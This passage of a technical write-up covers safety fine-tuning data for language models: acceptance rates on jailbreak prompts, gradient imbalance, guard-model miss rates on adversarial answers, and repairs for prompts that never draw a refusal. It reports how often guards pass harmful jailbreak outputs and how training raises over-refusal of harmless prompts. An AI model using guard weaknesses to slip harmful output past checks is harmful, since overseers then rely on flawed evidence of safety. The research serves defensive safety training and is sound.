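Refusal steering requires estimating two acceptance rates, one with the added instruction and one without. Lee and colleagues use the ratio of the two rates to measure how much steering amplifies acceptance.

Suppose that the guard accepts none of 64 answers. The estimate is zero, but a prompt with acceptance rate $\alpha$ gives this result with probability $(1-\alpha)^{64}$, which stays above 5% until

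$$\alpha = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.046.$$

If none of 64 sampled answers is accepted, the acceptance rate could still be as high as about 4.6% at 95% confidence. For $K$ answers, the limit is roughly $3/K$, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 answers with no acceptances. The role-play prompt, which has an acceptance rate of 1%, would produce no accepted answer in 64 attempts about 53% of the time.

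One acceptance in 64 isn't much more informative. The acceptance rate could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 8.3%, a thirtyfold range, according to the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that remains reliable near zero. With 32 acceptances, the interval runs from 38% to 62%. For the prompt with one acceptance, the weight under the unnormalised loss is uncertain by almost the same factor of thirty, while the weight under the normalised loss, $1-\alpha$, lies between 0.92 and 1.

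### A measured pool of prompts

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed published measurement of this kind. They sampled 64 answers at temperature 1 to each of 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. Three guard models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3) judged every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of its 64 answers that counted as harmful.

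For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,607 prompts never drew a harmful answer, 5 always did, and 2,388 were mixed. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the counts were 2,504, 8 and 2,488. Gupta and colleagues trained only on the mixed prompts, because the others had either no harmful answer to correct or no safe answer to imitate.

The table shows the full distribution. Its last three columns are calculated from the 8B counts, using the middle of each band and the one-logit weights.

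| Harmful rate | 8B prompts | 3B prompts | Gradient share, unnormalised | Gradient share, GRPO | Gradient share, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no safe answer) |
| 80% up to 100% | 115 | 116 | 4% | 5% | 20% |
| 60–80% | 124 | 174 | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 40–60% | 197 | 267 | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 370 | 406 | 30% | 23% | 22% |
| 10–20% | 339 | 360 | 17% | 17% | 10% |
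| 5–10% | 502 | 465 | 13% | 18% | 7% |
| Above 0, below 5% | 741 | 700 | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| 0% | 2,607 | 2,504 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The figures for the low end of the distribution are approximate. Gupta and colleagues write that 76% of the easier half of the 8B model's mixed prompts drew at most 3 harmful answers in 64. That would put about 907 prompts below 5%, but their table has only 741.

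Very few prompts in this pool are hard. The 115 mixed prompts with a harmful rate of at least 80% make up 2.3% of the sample and contribute a slightly larger share of the unnormalised gradient. The imbalance is milder than in the example with three phishing prompts, where the role-play was a third of the data but contributed only 3% of the gradient, because most of the other prompts here are so easy that they contribute almost nothing. About two thirds of the unnormalised gradient comes from prompts with harmful rates between 10% and 60%. A model that had lost more of its refusals would have a different distribution, and probably a larger imbalance.

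A benchmark score would not have shown the distribution. The bands imply a mean harmful rate of about 10% for the 8B model and 12% for the 3B model. On WildJailbreak's separate test set, with one answer per prompt at temperature zero, the attack success rates before training were 11.5% and 20.1%, respectively. The two models look much further apart on the test set than in the pool their training data came from.

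Measuring the pool took 320,000 answers and 960,000 guard verdicts per model, and the result starts going out of date once training begins. Repeating this at every checkpoint would take a lot of compute. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose an indicator that needs less compute. It compares a model's internal activations on harmful prompts with those of a well-behaved reference model, without generating any answers. Its correlation with measured safety was 0.93 across 18 model variants. A developer could use it to decide when to measure again, but it scores whole models and doesn't give acceptance rates for individual prompts.

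### Shares of examples, loss and gradient

Once each prompt has an estimate, the developer can sort the prompts into bands like those in the table. Sorting by an estimate exaggerates the extremes, because some prompts end up by chance in the band with no accepted answers. For example, a prompt with an acceptance rate of 0.03 has a 14% chance of getting no accepted answers in 64 samples. To remove this bias, the developer can use half of the answers to assign prompts to bands and the other half to estimate each band's average rate.

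The share of examples is the easiest measure to compute, but it can be very misleading. If a developer pooled every accepted answer from the 8B model, the 2,607 prompts that never failed would supply about 58% of the training examples but almost none of the gradient. The 115 hardest mixed prompts would supply about 0.3% of the examples and 4% of the gradient.

The share of the loss is not much better. For an accepted answer, $p(y \mid x) = \alpha(x)\,p^{+}(y \mid x)$, so its loss splits into two parts:

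$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p^{+}(y \mid x) - \log \alpha(x).$$

Only the second part, 0.1 for the blunt request and 4.6 for the role-play, depends on the acceptance rate. The first part reflects the model's ordinary uncertainty about wording and grows with the length of the answer. If the first part is 50 for both prompts, the losses are 50.1 and 54.6, a difference of 9%, although the gradient on the logit from one accepted answer is ten times as large for the role-play. Loss curves broken down by difficulty can therefore look similar even when the gradients are imbalanced.

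To measure the gradient, the developer computes each band's contribution to the total at the current parameters, without taking a training step. Call the contribution of band $k$ $g_k$ and the sum over all bands $g$. Because gradients add as vectors, the share has to account for direction:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{g_k \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}.$$

These shares add up to one. A negative share means the band's gradient opposes the overall update, and a developer would want to know if this happens with the hardest prompts.

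Noise also lengthens measured gradients, especially for hard prompts. In the one-logit model with 64 answers, the squared gradient for the role-play comes out about 2.5 times too large on average, while the error for the blunt request is 0.2%. A hard band can therefore seem to contribute a lot when much of its measured gradient is noise. To correct for this, the developer can split the band's data into two independent halves, compute a gradient from each, and take their inner product, which on average equals the squared length of the true gradient.

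Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured gradients by task rather than by level of difficulty. They trained models with GRPO on equal mixtures of tasks and tracked each task's average squared gradient length. On one mixture of three mathematics datasets, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others, yet it improved least after the halfway point. Neither average reward nor the length of prompts or answers explained the differences between tasks.

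This is a problem for any share computed from acceptance rates alone, including those in the table above. The one-logit model assumes that prompts with equal acceptance rates have equally long gradients, but Wu and colleagues found large differences in length that no such statistic could explain. Within a single task, however, gradient length rose with the size of the advantage, GRPO's score for an answer relative to its group. The calculated shares are probably more reliable for comparing role-plays with each other than with, say, encoded requests.

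### Four ways to summarise the imbalance

The simplest summary of the imbalance is the ratio of the highest acceptance rate to the lowest, which is 90 for the three phishing prompts. The ratio depends on only two prompts, so it can be the same for a dataset with one hard prompt and a dataset with a thousand. It is also infinite if any prompt has no accepted answers, as five do in the 8B pool. Leaving such prompts out caps the measured ratio at $K$, so a developer who samples more answers per prompt may find a larger ratio in the same data.

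The coverage gap is the share of harmful prompts that drop out because the guard accepted none of their answers. Its expected value is the average of $(1-\alpha)^K$ over the prompts. In GRPO, the same expression with the group size in place of $K$ gives the expected share of all-unsafe groups. Reweighting cannot help the prompts that drop out, but their share too depends on how many answers are sampled per prompt. For the 8B pool, the gap is 0.1% with 64 answers per prompt, and would be about 2% with five and 10% with one. The measure also counts a prompt with one accepted answer as fully covered.

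The effective number of prompts measures how concentrated the training is. If prompt $i$ has weight $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of prompts when all weights are the same and falls to one when a single prompt has all the weight. Survey statisticians use the same formula for unequally weighted samples. For the 5,000 prompts in the 8B pool, the one-logit weights give about 1,550 under the unnormalised loss, 2,040 under GRPO and 1,040 under the normalised loss. So at least half of the pool is effectively idle under any of them, mostly because the model already refuses those prompts. The number does not show which prompts have the weight. The normalised loss scores worst here, and it is the one that gives hard prompts the most.

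The gradient share by difficulty band comes closest to what a developer wants to know, and it is the only one of the four measures that would reveal a reversal like that. But it takes more work to compute and describes only one moment in training. It also doesn't show how much the model learns from each unit of gradient. Wu and colleagues tested this by sampling tasks in proportion to their gradient length. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on the mixture of different tasks and from 69.7% to 66.0% on the mathematics mixture. The model may learn little from a band with a large share, and it may improve on a band with a small share because of what it learns from other bands.

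The coverage gap and the gradient shares together seem sufficient for most purposes, as long as the developer reports the number of samples along with the gap. All four measures assume that the guard's judgments are correct.

### Guard errors matter more on hard prompts

Let $s$ be the true safe rate of a prompt, the probability that an answer really is safe. Until now the guard has been perfect, so $s$ and $\alpha$ were the same. Suppose instead that the guard accepts 95% of safe answers and wrongly accepts 2% of unsafe ones. The acceptance rate becomes $0.95s + 0.02(1-s)$, and the share of accepted answers that really are safe is

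$$\frac{0.95\,s}{0.95\,s + 0.02\,(1-s)}.$$

The share of accepted answers that are safe is 99.8% for the blunt request ($s = 0.9$), about 95% for the translation request ($s = 0.3$), and only about 32% for the role-play ($s = 0.01$). The guard's error rates are the same in each case, but safe answers to the role-play are rare. Of 10,000 answers to it, 100 are safe and 9,900 are harmful, and the guard accepts 95 of the safe ones and 198 of the harmful ones.

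The measured acceptance rate of the role-play is then 0.029, nearly three times the true safe rate. No prompt's measured rate can fall below 0.02, so this guard cannot distinguish a prompt that the model answers safely 1% of the time from one that it never answers safely. With 64 samples, a prompt that the model never answers safely has a 73% chance of getting at least one accepted answer. A developer who keeps sampling until the coverage gap closes will therefore accept some harmful answers.

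Raising the weight of hard prompts makes this worse. If the developer samples equally from the three prompts and pools all accepted answers, 3% of the examples are harmful. If each prompt counts equally, as under the normalised loss, harmful answers make up 24% of the weight, nearly all of it from the role-play. A model that matched the accepted distribution would still answer the role-play harmfully two times in three. The guard accepts exactly these kinds of harmful answer, so the measured acceptance rate would be close to 100%. Evaluating the trained model with the guard that filtered its data therefore gives only weak evidence of safety on hard prompts.

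### Measured error rates on adversarial prompts

Real guards seem to be worse than the one in this example, at least on jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested their automated judge on 859 human-labeled answers from 10 attacks on 12 systems. It passed 16.4% of the harmful answers, even though they had tuned it to keep that figure low, and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers to an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a request. One of the researchers labeled 48 answers harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of those and wrongly flagged 20 of the rest.

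The next table puts these error rates into the same calculation.

| Guard | Safe answers accepted | Harmful answers accepted | Accepted answers that are safe, s = 0.9 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 2% | 99.8% | 95% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, from Wan and colleagues | 98% | 6.3% | 99% | 87% | 14% |
| Judge ensemble, from Maple and colleagues | 62% | 16.4% | 97% | 62% | 4% |

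Neither measured row is precise. Three misses out of 48 are compatible with a true miss rate from 2% to 17%, which covers both the invented example and the figure from Maple and colleagues. The labels also came from a single annotator, and others might disagree about what is harmful. Still, a guard would need a much lower miss rate than either row shows to produce mostly clean data at a true safe rate of 0.01.

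Other measurements vary widely. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), WildGuard agreed with a human annotator on 96% of 180 answers to harmful prompts. That figure doesn't separate wrongly accepted answers from wrongly rejected ones, and only wrongly accepted answers put harmful text into the training set. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of harmful answers across five benchmarks, compared with 72% for WildGuard and 83% for the strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Not all of those benchmarks are adversarial. Different definitions of harm probably explain part of Llama Guard's low figure, since it does far better on some of the benchmarks than on others.

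Guard accuracy also depends on the type of answer. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that WildGuard labeled 71% of garbled outputs unsafe, so a model that breaks down into nonsense under attack can look as if it complied. Guards may also do worse on attacks that are not in public datasets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), guards detected 54–91% of public adversarial prompts but only 3–50% of newly written ones. This is only indirect evidence of how well guards judge answers, because the test had them classify prompts.

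A developer might count refusals instead of using a guard model, but the two methods measure different things. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a refusal detector and Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, or about 11%.

### What a developer can do about guard errors

Majority voting, as in the Gupta pool, would help a great deal if guards made their mistakes independently. Three independent guards with the invented error rates would wrongly accept about 0.1% of harmful answers, and 89% of the accepted role-play answers would be safe. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that guards tend to fail on the same answers. It compared four judges with human labels on answers to HarmBench prompts, and for several kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. When the other three judges were all wrong about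 an answer, the fourth was far less accurate than usual. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had already called harmful, so the paper's main result, that judges perform close to chance, applies to difficult cases and is little evidence of how often guards miss harm.

Voting also has to suppress false alarms, which can make an easy prompt look mixed. If a guard wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, a prompt that the model always answers safely would still have a 73% chance of having at least one of 64 answers flagged as harmful. The Gupta ensemble must have a lower false-alarm rate than that on many prompts, since more than half of the prompts in its pool had no flagged answers. Still, the model may well have never failed on some of the prompts with a single flagged answer out of 64.

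A statistical correction exists for average rates. If $t$ is the share of safe answers that the guard accepts and $f$ is the share of harmful answers that it accepts, then

$$s = \frac{\alpha - f}{t - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using with $t$ and $f$ estimated from a human-labeled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same relationship between true and observed rates as the calculation above. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $t - f$ is small. With the error rates from Maple and colleagues, $t - f$ is 0.46. If the true rate were 1%, a corrected estimate from 64 answers to the role-play would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The correction is therefore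 too imprecise to use on single hard prompts, though it can work for the average over a large band. It doesn't clean the training data, because it doesn't identify which accepted answers are harmful.

It also requires error rates for the band in question. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its judge's errors by type of harm and by target model, using 600 human-labeled answers, and a developer could do the same by difficulty. For training data, a more direct check is to have people read a random sample of the accepted answers from the hardest band. If 32 of 100 are safe, the true share is probably between 24% and 42%, and the developer knows not to give that band more weight until the guard improves.

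## Getting a training example for every harmful prompt

If the guard accepts none of the model's answers to a harmful prompt, that prompt has no training example. The developer can leave the prompt out, sample more answers, use refusal steering with a mild or a strong instruction, reuse a refusal that the model gave to another prompt, or have another model or a person write one. With refusal steering, the developer leaves the instruction out of the training examples, so that the model learns to refuse without it.

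Leaving prompts out can shrink a dataset a lot. *SafeChain* (2025) kept a prompt only if all five answers to it were safe, which reduced 50,000 prompts to about 40,000.

### Retrying and borrowing

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage gap and tried to close it. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. They generated 40,293 harmful political prompts, sampled one answer to each with refusal steering, and kept a prompt only if the guard model WildGuard classified the answer as a refusal. This filter removed 8,009 prompts, or 19.88%.

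One remedy, Escalate, retries the failed prompts in up to four tiers. It samples again with the same instruction, then switches to a stronger instruction, then samples again with that one. Only 79 prompts (0.20%) still had no refusal after the last tier. Escalate ran on a separate build of the dataset with about 40,500 prompts, so this percentage and the earlier one don't describe exactly the same prompts.

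López-Ávila and colleagues didn't record how many prompts each tier recovered, so we can't tell directly whether the extra samples or the stronger instruction was mainly responsible. A rough calculation suggests it was the instruction. If every prompt had the same 80% chance of drawing a refusal, four independent attempts would leave 0.16% of prompts without one, which is close to the actual result. But prompts usually differ, and the ones that fail once are mostly the ones likely to fail again. If three quarters of the prompts always drew a refusal and the rest did so 20% of the time, one attempt would still miss 20% of the prompts, but four would miss about 10%. So unless these political prompts were nearly all equally likely to draw a refusal, resampling alone would have left many more of them without one.

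Their other remedy, Graft, gives each failed prompt a refusal that the model wrote for a different prompt in the same dataset, instead of making further attempts. The borrowed refusal must contain a recognisable refusal phrase and share few words with its original prompt, so that it makes sense as a reply to something else. The same refusal can be used for several prompts. Graft supplies all the missing examples with almost no extra computation, but about a fifth of the resulting training examples have a borrowed refusal.

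Escalate+Graft runs the retries first and borrows refusals only for the prompts that are left. If about as few prompts are left as in the Escalate build, borrowed refusals make up a tiny part of the data, and the trained model should behave much like one trained on Escalate alone.

### Training on the repaired data

After four epochs (passes over the training data) on the Escalate refusals alone, Qwen3-8B refused 84.8% of the harmful political test prompts, up from 9.5% before training. Its average rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak fell from 26.3% to 0.14%. It also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

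López-Ávila and colleagues plot results for Single-shot (one attempt and no repair), Graft, Escalate and Escalate+Graft at epochs 1, 4 and 12. All four made the model refuse far more political prompts than before. The researchers give exact figures for only some of the runs, and no method is consistently best in those figures. The table shows the share of harmful political prompts refused after 12 epochs, including for a second model. The benign data are 5,000 examples from SafeChain.

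| Training data | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Escalate | 83.4% | 56.0% |
| Escalate and benign data | 84.2% | 54.4% |
| Graft and benign data | 79.5% | 79.2% |

With benign data included, Escalate beats Graft by about 5 points on Qwen and loses to it by about 25 points on the DeepSeek model. The Qwen difference is barely larger than chance variation. Repeating three Qwen training runs with a second random seed changed political refusal by up to 4.1 points and over-refusal by up to 8.0.

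Over-refusal rates don't consistently favor one strategy either. At epoch 4, with the SafeChain benign data, Qwen refused 15.2% of safe XSTest prompts after Single-shot training and 25.2% after Graft. When the benign answers came from Qwen, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%. The paper explicitly claims no final ranking of the strategies and presents Graft and Escalate only as ways to keep difficult prompts in the training data.

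These test sets also don't isolate prompts like the 8,009 that Single-shot lost, so a large improvement on the prompts the repair was meant to help could be hard to see in the average. There is some reason to expect the average to change little. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, training s1.1-7B on 10 examples from DirectRefusal raised its average rate of safe answers on three benchmarks from 38.3% to 89.3%, and training on 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. If a few examples teach a model to refuse most harmful prompts, adding the missing fifth of a dataset can matter only for the remaining prompts, which made up 14% of the WildJailbreak test after the 10-example training.

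### The cost of sampling until an answer passes

Escalate stops after a few tries, but a developer could keep sampling. One accepted answer takes an average of $1/\alpha$ samples, so $m$ of them take an average of $m/\alpha$. Ten accepted answers take on average 11 samples for the blunt request, 33 for the translation request and 1,000 for the role-play. Equalising the number of examples across prompts therefore takes the most samples on the hardest prompts, where the number needed is also hard to predict. For the role-play, it has a standard deviation of about 315, so a developer who plans for exactly 1,000 samples will fall short about half the time.

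The total number of samples needed depends on how many prompts are hard. For the 5,000 adversarial prompts that Gupta and colleagues measured, getting one accepted answer per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct would take roughly 6,800 samples, based on the middle of each difficulty band. The 115 hardest mixed prompts would use about 17% of them. This estimate excludes the five prompts that never drew a safe answer, on which the developer could use any number of samples. If every prompt in the pool were as hard as the role-play, the total would be 500,000 samples.

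For small models, sampling time may not be the main constraint. Lee and colleagues spent 0.45 hours generating data for Qwen3-0.6B and 2.6 hours training on it, so sampling five times as much would still have taken less time than training.

Guard errors are a stronger reason not to sample a very hard prompt for a long time. With the hypothetical guard from the earlier calculations, only about a third of the accepted answers to the role-play are safe. If a refusal instruction raised the true safe rate to 80%, more than 99% of the accepted answers would be safe. Steering therefore produces cleaner data and requires fewer samples.

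### Two ways to divide a sampling budget

Mathematics training has the same coverage problem, and researchers there have developed rules for deciding which prompts get more samples. Neither of the two methods below seems to have a published test on safety data. The closest safety work is probably *SAVeR²*, which uses difficulty to choose prompts but not to decide how many answers to sample for each.

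Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the older method in *DART-Math*. They examined MetaMathQA, a popular dataset built by rejection sampling, and found that it had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in its source. They proposed two alternatives to sampling every problem the same number of times. Uniform keeps sampling until each problem has the same number of correct solutions, 40 in their dataset. Prop2Diff makes the number of correct solutions proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest.

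Trained on datasets of about the same size, Llama3-8B averaged 35.2% accuracy over six benchmarks with equal sampling, 38.7% with Uniform and 39.7% with Prop2Diff. The gains were only about one point on Llama3-70B and DeepSeekMath-7B. Tong and colleagues suggest that those models had already learned most of what they could from the problems.

The sampling took a lot of computing because of the hardest problems. With a cap of 2,048 samples per problem, Uniform could fill the quota for over 90% of problems with about 5 million samples. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to do the same. Sampling continued until over 95% of problems had their quota, which took about 150 million samples and 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. The paper says such high coverage is probably unnecessary.

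In a side experiment, they made sure that every hard problem in the equally sampled dataset had at least one correct solution. This did little for accuracy on MATH, the harder of their two main benchmarks, and they conclude that complex problems need more examples. Closing the coverage gap may therefore not help much by itself. It might help more in safety training, because refusals are more alike than solutions to different math problems. Also, in a dataset with one answer per prompt, a single refusal isn't outnumbered by dozens of answers to each easy prompt.

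The newer method, GVM-RAFT, also considers how much each accepted answer would change the model. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, start from the normalised loss and ask how to divide a fixed number of samples so that the gradient is as free of noise as possible. If prompt $i$ gets $n_i$ samples and the gradients of its accepted answers have typical length $G_i$, it adds at most $G_i^2/(\alpha_i n_i)$ to the variance. The total is smallest when one more sample would reduce every prompt's term by the same amount, which happens when

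$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}.$$

Because of the square root, this rule increases sampling less than Uniform does as the acceptance rate falls. If a prompt's acceptance rate falls a hundredfold and its gradient length stays the same, the prompt gets 10 times as many samples, compared with 100 times as many under Uniform.

Yao and colleagues penalize prompts with very low acceptance rates, because the model may be unable to solve them or the reference answer may be wrong. With their settings, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{\alpha_i + 0.001/\alpha_i}$. For equal gradient lengths, the number of samples now rises as the acceptance rate drops to about 3%, then falls as it drops further. A prompt with an acceptance rate of one in 1,000 gets a third as many samples as the role-play.

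The next table shows how each rule divides 300 samples among the three phishing prompts, with the expected number of accepted answers in brackets. It uses the one-logit model, in which an accepted answer's gradient has length $1-\alpha$. The inverse accuracy rule allocates samples in proportion to each prompt's failure rate. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this simpler rule as a baseline.

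| Rule | Blunt request | Translation | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 100 (90) | 100 (30) | 100 (1.0) |
| Inverse accuracy | 17 (15) | 117 (35) | 166 (1.7) |
| GVM-RAFT with penalty | 7 (6.5) | 87 (26) | 205 (2.1) |
| GVM-RAFT without penalty | 3 (2.5) | 34 (10) | 263 (2.6) |
| Uniform | 3 (2.9) | 10 (2.9) | 287 (2.9) |
| Prop2Diff | 0.3 (0.3) | 7 (2.1) | 293 (2.9) |

Every rule gets fewer than three accepted answers to the role-play out of 300 samples. Reallocating samples can at most triple the number of accepted answers that equal sampling gives here, whereas a refusal instruction that raised the acceptance rate to 0.8 would multiply it by 80.

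In Yao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding the allocation rule to rejection sampling raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.4% to 39.6%, and adding it to GRPO raised accuracy from 38.1% to 40.4%. For the 7B model, the gains were 0.1 and 0.8 points. Training also converged two to four times as fast when measured in update steps, but this measure leaves out the extra samples used to estimate each prompt's acceptance rate and gradient length.

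Those estimates would be a problem in safety training because they come from only 8 to 32 initial samples per prompt. The role-play would have no accepted answer 92% of the time with 8 samples and 72% of the time with 32. Its estimated acceptance rate would then be zero, and the penalised rule would give it no further samples. Stopping there makes sense for a mathematics problem with a wrong reference answer, but developers especially want to fix the model's response to a harmful prompt that always draws a harmful answer. Anyone who adapts the method should probably use stronger steering on such prompts instead.

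### Refusals from another writer

The remaining option is to write the refusal outside the model's normal sampling. According to López-Ávila and colleagues, UnsafeChain, a 2025 dataset by Tomar, Nakov and Wang, pairs hard prompts that first drew unsafe outputs with corrected answers as training targets. Prompts are included because the first answer failed, which is almost the reverse of SafeChain's selection rule. The developer therefore gets examples for prompts that rejection sampling misses, without waiting for a rare safe answer.

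Any teacher can damage the trained model's reasoning, and the damage can be large even when the two models are about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on safety data written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. That dataset replaced all of the model's own answers, so using a teacher for only the last few prompts should do much less damage.

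A developer can also ask the trained model to rewrite a refusal from another source in its own words. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests this, keeping the original text when the rewrite is too long or the model comments on the task instead of doing it. The table shows results for training on DirectRefusal.

| | Reasoning accuracy | Safe answers, three benchmarks | Safe answers, WildJailbreak |
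|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, untrained | 57.8% | 38.3% | 48.8% |
| Original refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Rewritten refusals | 48.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| s1.1-32B, untrained | 68.4% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| Original refusals | 47.0% | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| Rewritten refusals | 60.1% | 93.9% | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered most of the lost reasoning accuracy on the 7B model and more than half on the 32B model. Most of the loss in safety was on WildJailbreak, where unsafe answers rose from 1.2% to 8.8% for the 7B model and from 8.4% to 18.0% for the 32B model. These adversarial prompts matter most to a developer repairing coverage. On R1-ACT, a dataset with more structured reasoning, rewriting raised reasoning accuracy from 21.1% to 42.3% and left the safety average unchanged.

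### Choosing a repair

| Option | Cost per missing prompt | Fit to the prompt | Closeness to the model's own style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample longer | About $1/\alpha$ answers | Good | Closest, if the guard is accurate |
| Steer harder | Usually a few answers | Good | Close, though the instruction can change the mix of refusals |
| Borrow a refusal | Almost nothing | Poor | The model's own wording, but written for another prompt |
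| Have another writer correct the answer | One outside answer | Good | Usually the furthest |
| Rewrite an outside refusal | One outside answer and one short generation | Good | Closer than the original |

These ratings are partly judgment, since nobody seems to have compared all five on the same prompts. Steering harder looks like the best first step because it keeps the answer specific to the request, and the result from Escalate suggests that a few attempts can close nearly the whole gap. Sampling longer without the instruction makes sense for prompts like the translation request, where three or four samples are enough and there is little reason to change the model's usual mix of refusals.

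Borrowing is harder to judge. A grafted refusal can't explain what is wrong with the specific request, and a model that sees the same generic text after many prompts may learn to produce it too readily. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives some indirect evidence of the second problem. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every safety-training response made models refuse more harmless requests, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Graft draws on many different refusals, so the effect should be weaker, and weaker still if borrowing supplies 0.2% of the examples instead of 20%.

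A developer should read the last few prompts before borrowing or commissioning refusals for them. If a model keeps answering a prompt after several instructions to refuse, the model may have a serious weakness, or the prompt may be harmless and not belong in the dataset. One person could read these 79 prompts in an afternoon, while checking all 8,009 would be a large job.

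## Selecting, weighting and ordering prompts by difficulty

Once every harmful prompt has a training example, the developer can still leave some examples out, give some more weight than others, and choose their order. These choices overlap because leaving out easy prompts raises the hard prompts' share of the gradient, as giving hard prompts more weight does, and the order also affects how much each example counts if the learning rate falls during training.

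### Training on the hardest half

Gupta and colleagues ran the most direct test of selection, using the 5,000 adversarial prompts whose harmful rates they had measured. For each prompt that had drawn both safe and harmful answers, they chose a random safe answer as the training target. They trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. In two further runs, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, paired with answers in which the model did not refuse.

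| Training data | WildJailbreak attack success | WildGuardMix attack success | Refusals, harmless but jailbreak-like | Refusals, ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B**, untrained | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
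| **Llama-3.2-3B**, untrained | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Without the harmless prompts, selection made little difference to safety. The hardest half did 1 point better on the 8B model and slightly worse on the 3B model, where both runs already brought attack success close to zero. With the harmless prompts mixed in, the hardest half cut WildJailbreak attack success from 7.9% to 5.1% on the 8B model and from 6.8% to 3.4% on the 3B model. On WildGuardMix, a second set of adversarial prompts, the 8B model trained on the random half did worse than the untrained model.

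The WildJailbreak test set is large enough that a gap of 2.8 points is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts. It could still come partly from random variation between training runs, because Gupta and colleagues list only one random seed.

Training on the hardest half also made both models refuse more harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so part of the safety gain may be a general readiness to refuse. Removing the harmless prompts from the random-half run lowers the 8B model's attack success rate from 7.9% to 3.1% but raises its false refusals from 30.0% to 78.6%. A straight line between those two results puts attack success at 6.0% when false refusals are at 49.0%. By this rough estimate, a developer could get 1.9 points of the 2.8-point safety gain just by mixing in fewer harmless prompts. The same calculation for the 3B model gives 2.1 of 3.4 points. Trade-off curves often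 bend below such a line, in which case selection accounts for even less of the gain.

The one-logit model suggests why. When each prompt has one training answer, its weight equals its harmful rate, and the hardest half of the 8B prompts has about 90% of the total weight, compared with 50% for a random half. The two runs use the same number of examples, but the hardest half pushes the model toward refusal almost twice as strongly.

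The "hardest half" also includes many prompts that are not very hard. It contains every prompt with a harmful rate above about 9% for the 8B model and 13% for the 3B model. Nearly two thirds of the prompts in the 8B half have harmful rates below 40%, so the model already answers them safely most of the time. The experiment therefore has little bearing on prompts as hard as the role-play.

The two runs also differed in prompt order. The hardest-half run trained on its prompts from hardest to easiest, while the random-half run trained on its prompts in random order. Gupta and colleagues tested both halfway through a cosine schedule, when the learning rate had fallen to about half its peak. The hardest prompts therefore came when the steps were largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selecting hard prompts from the effect of showing the hardest ones first.

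### Selecting prompts by a drop in refusal intention

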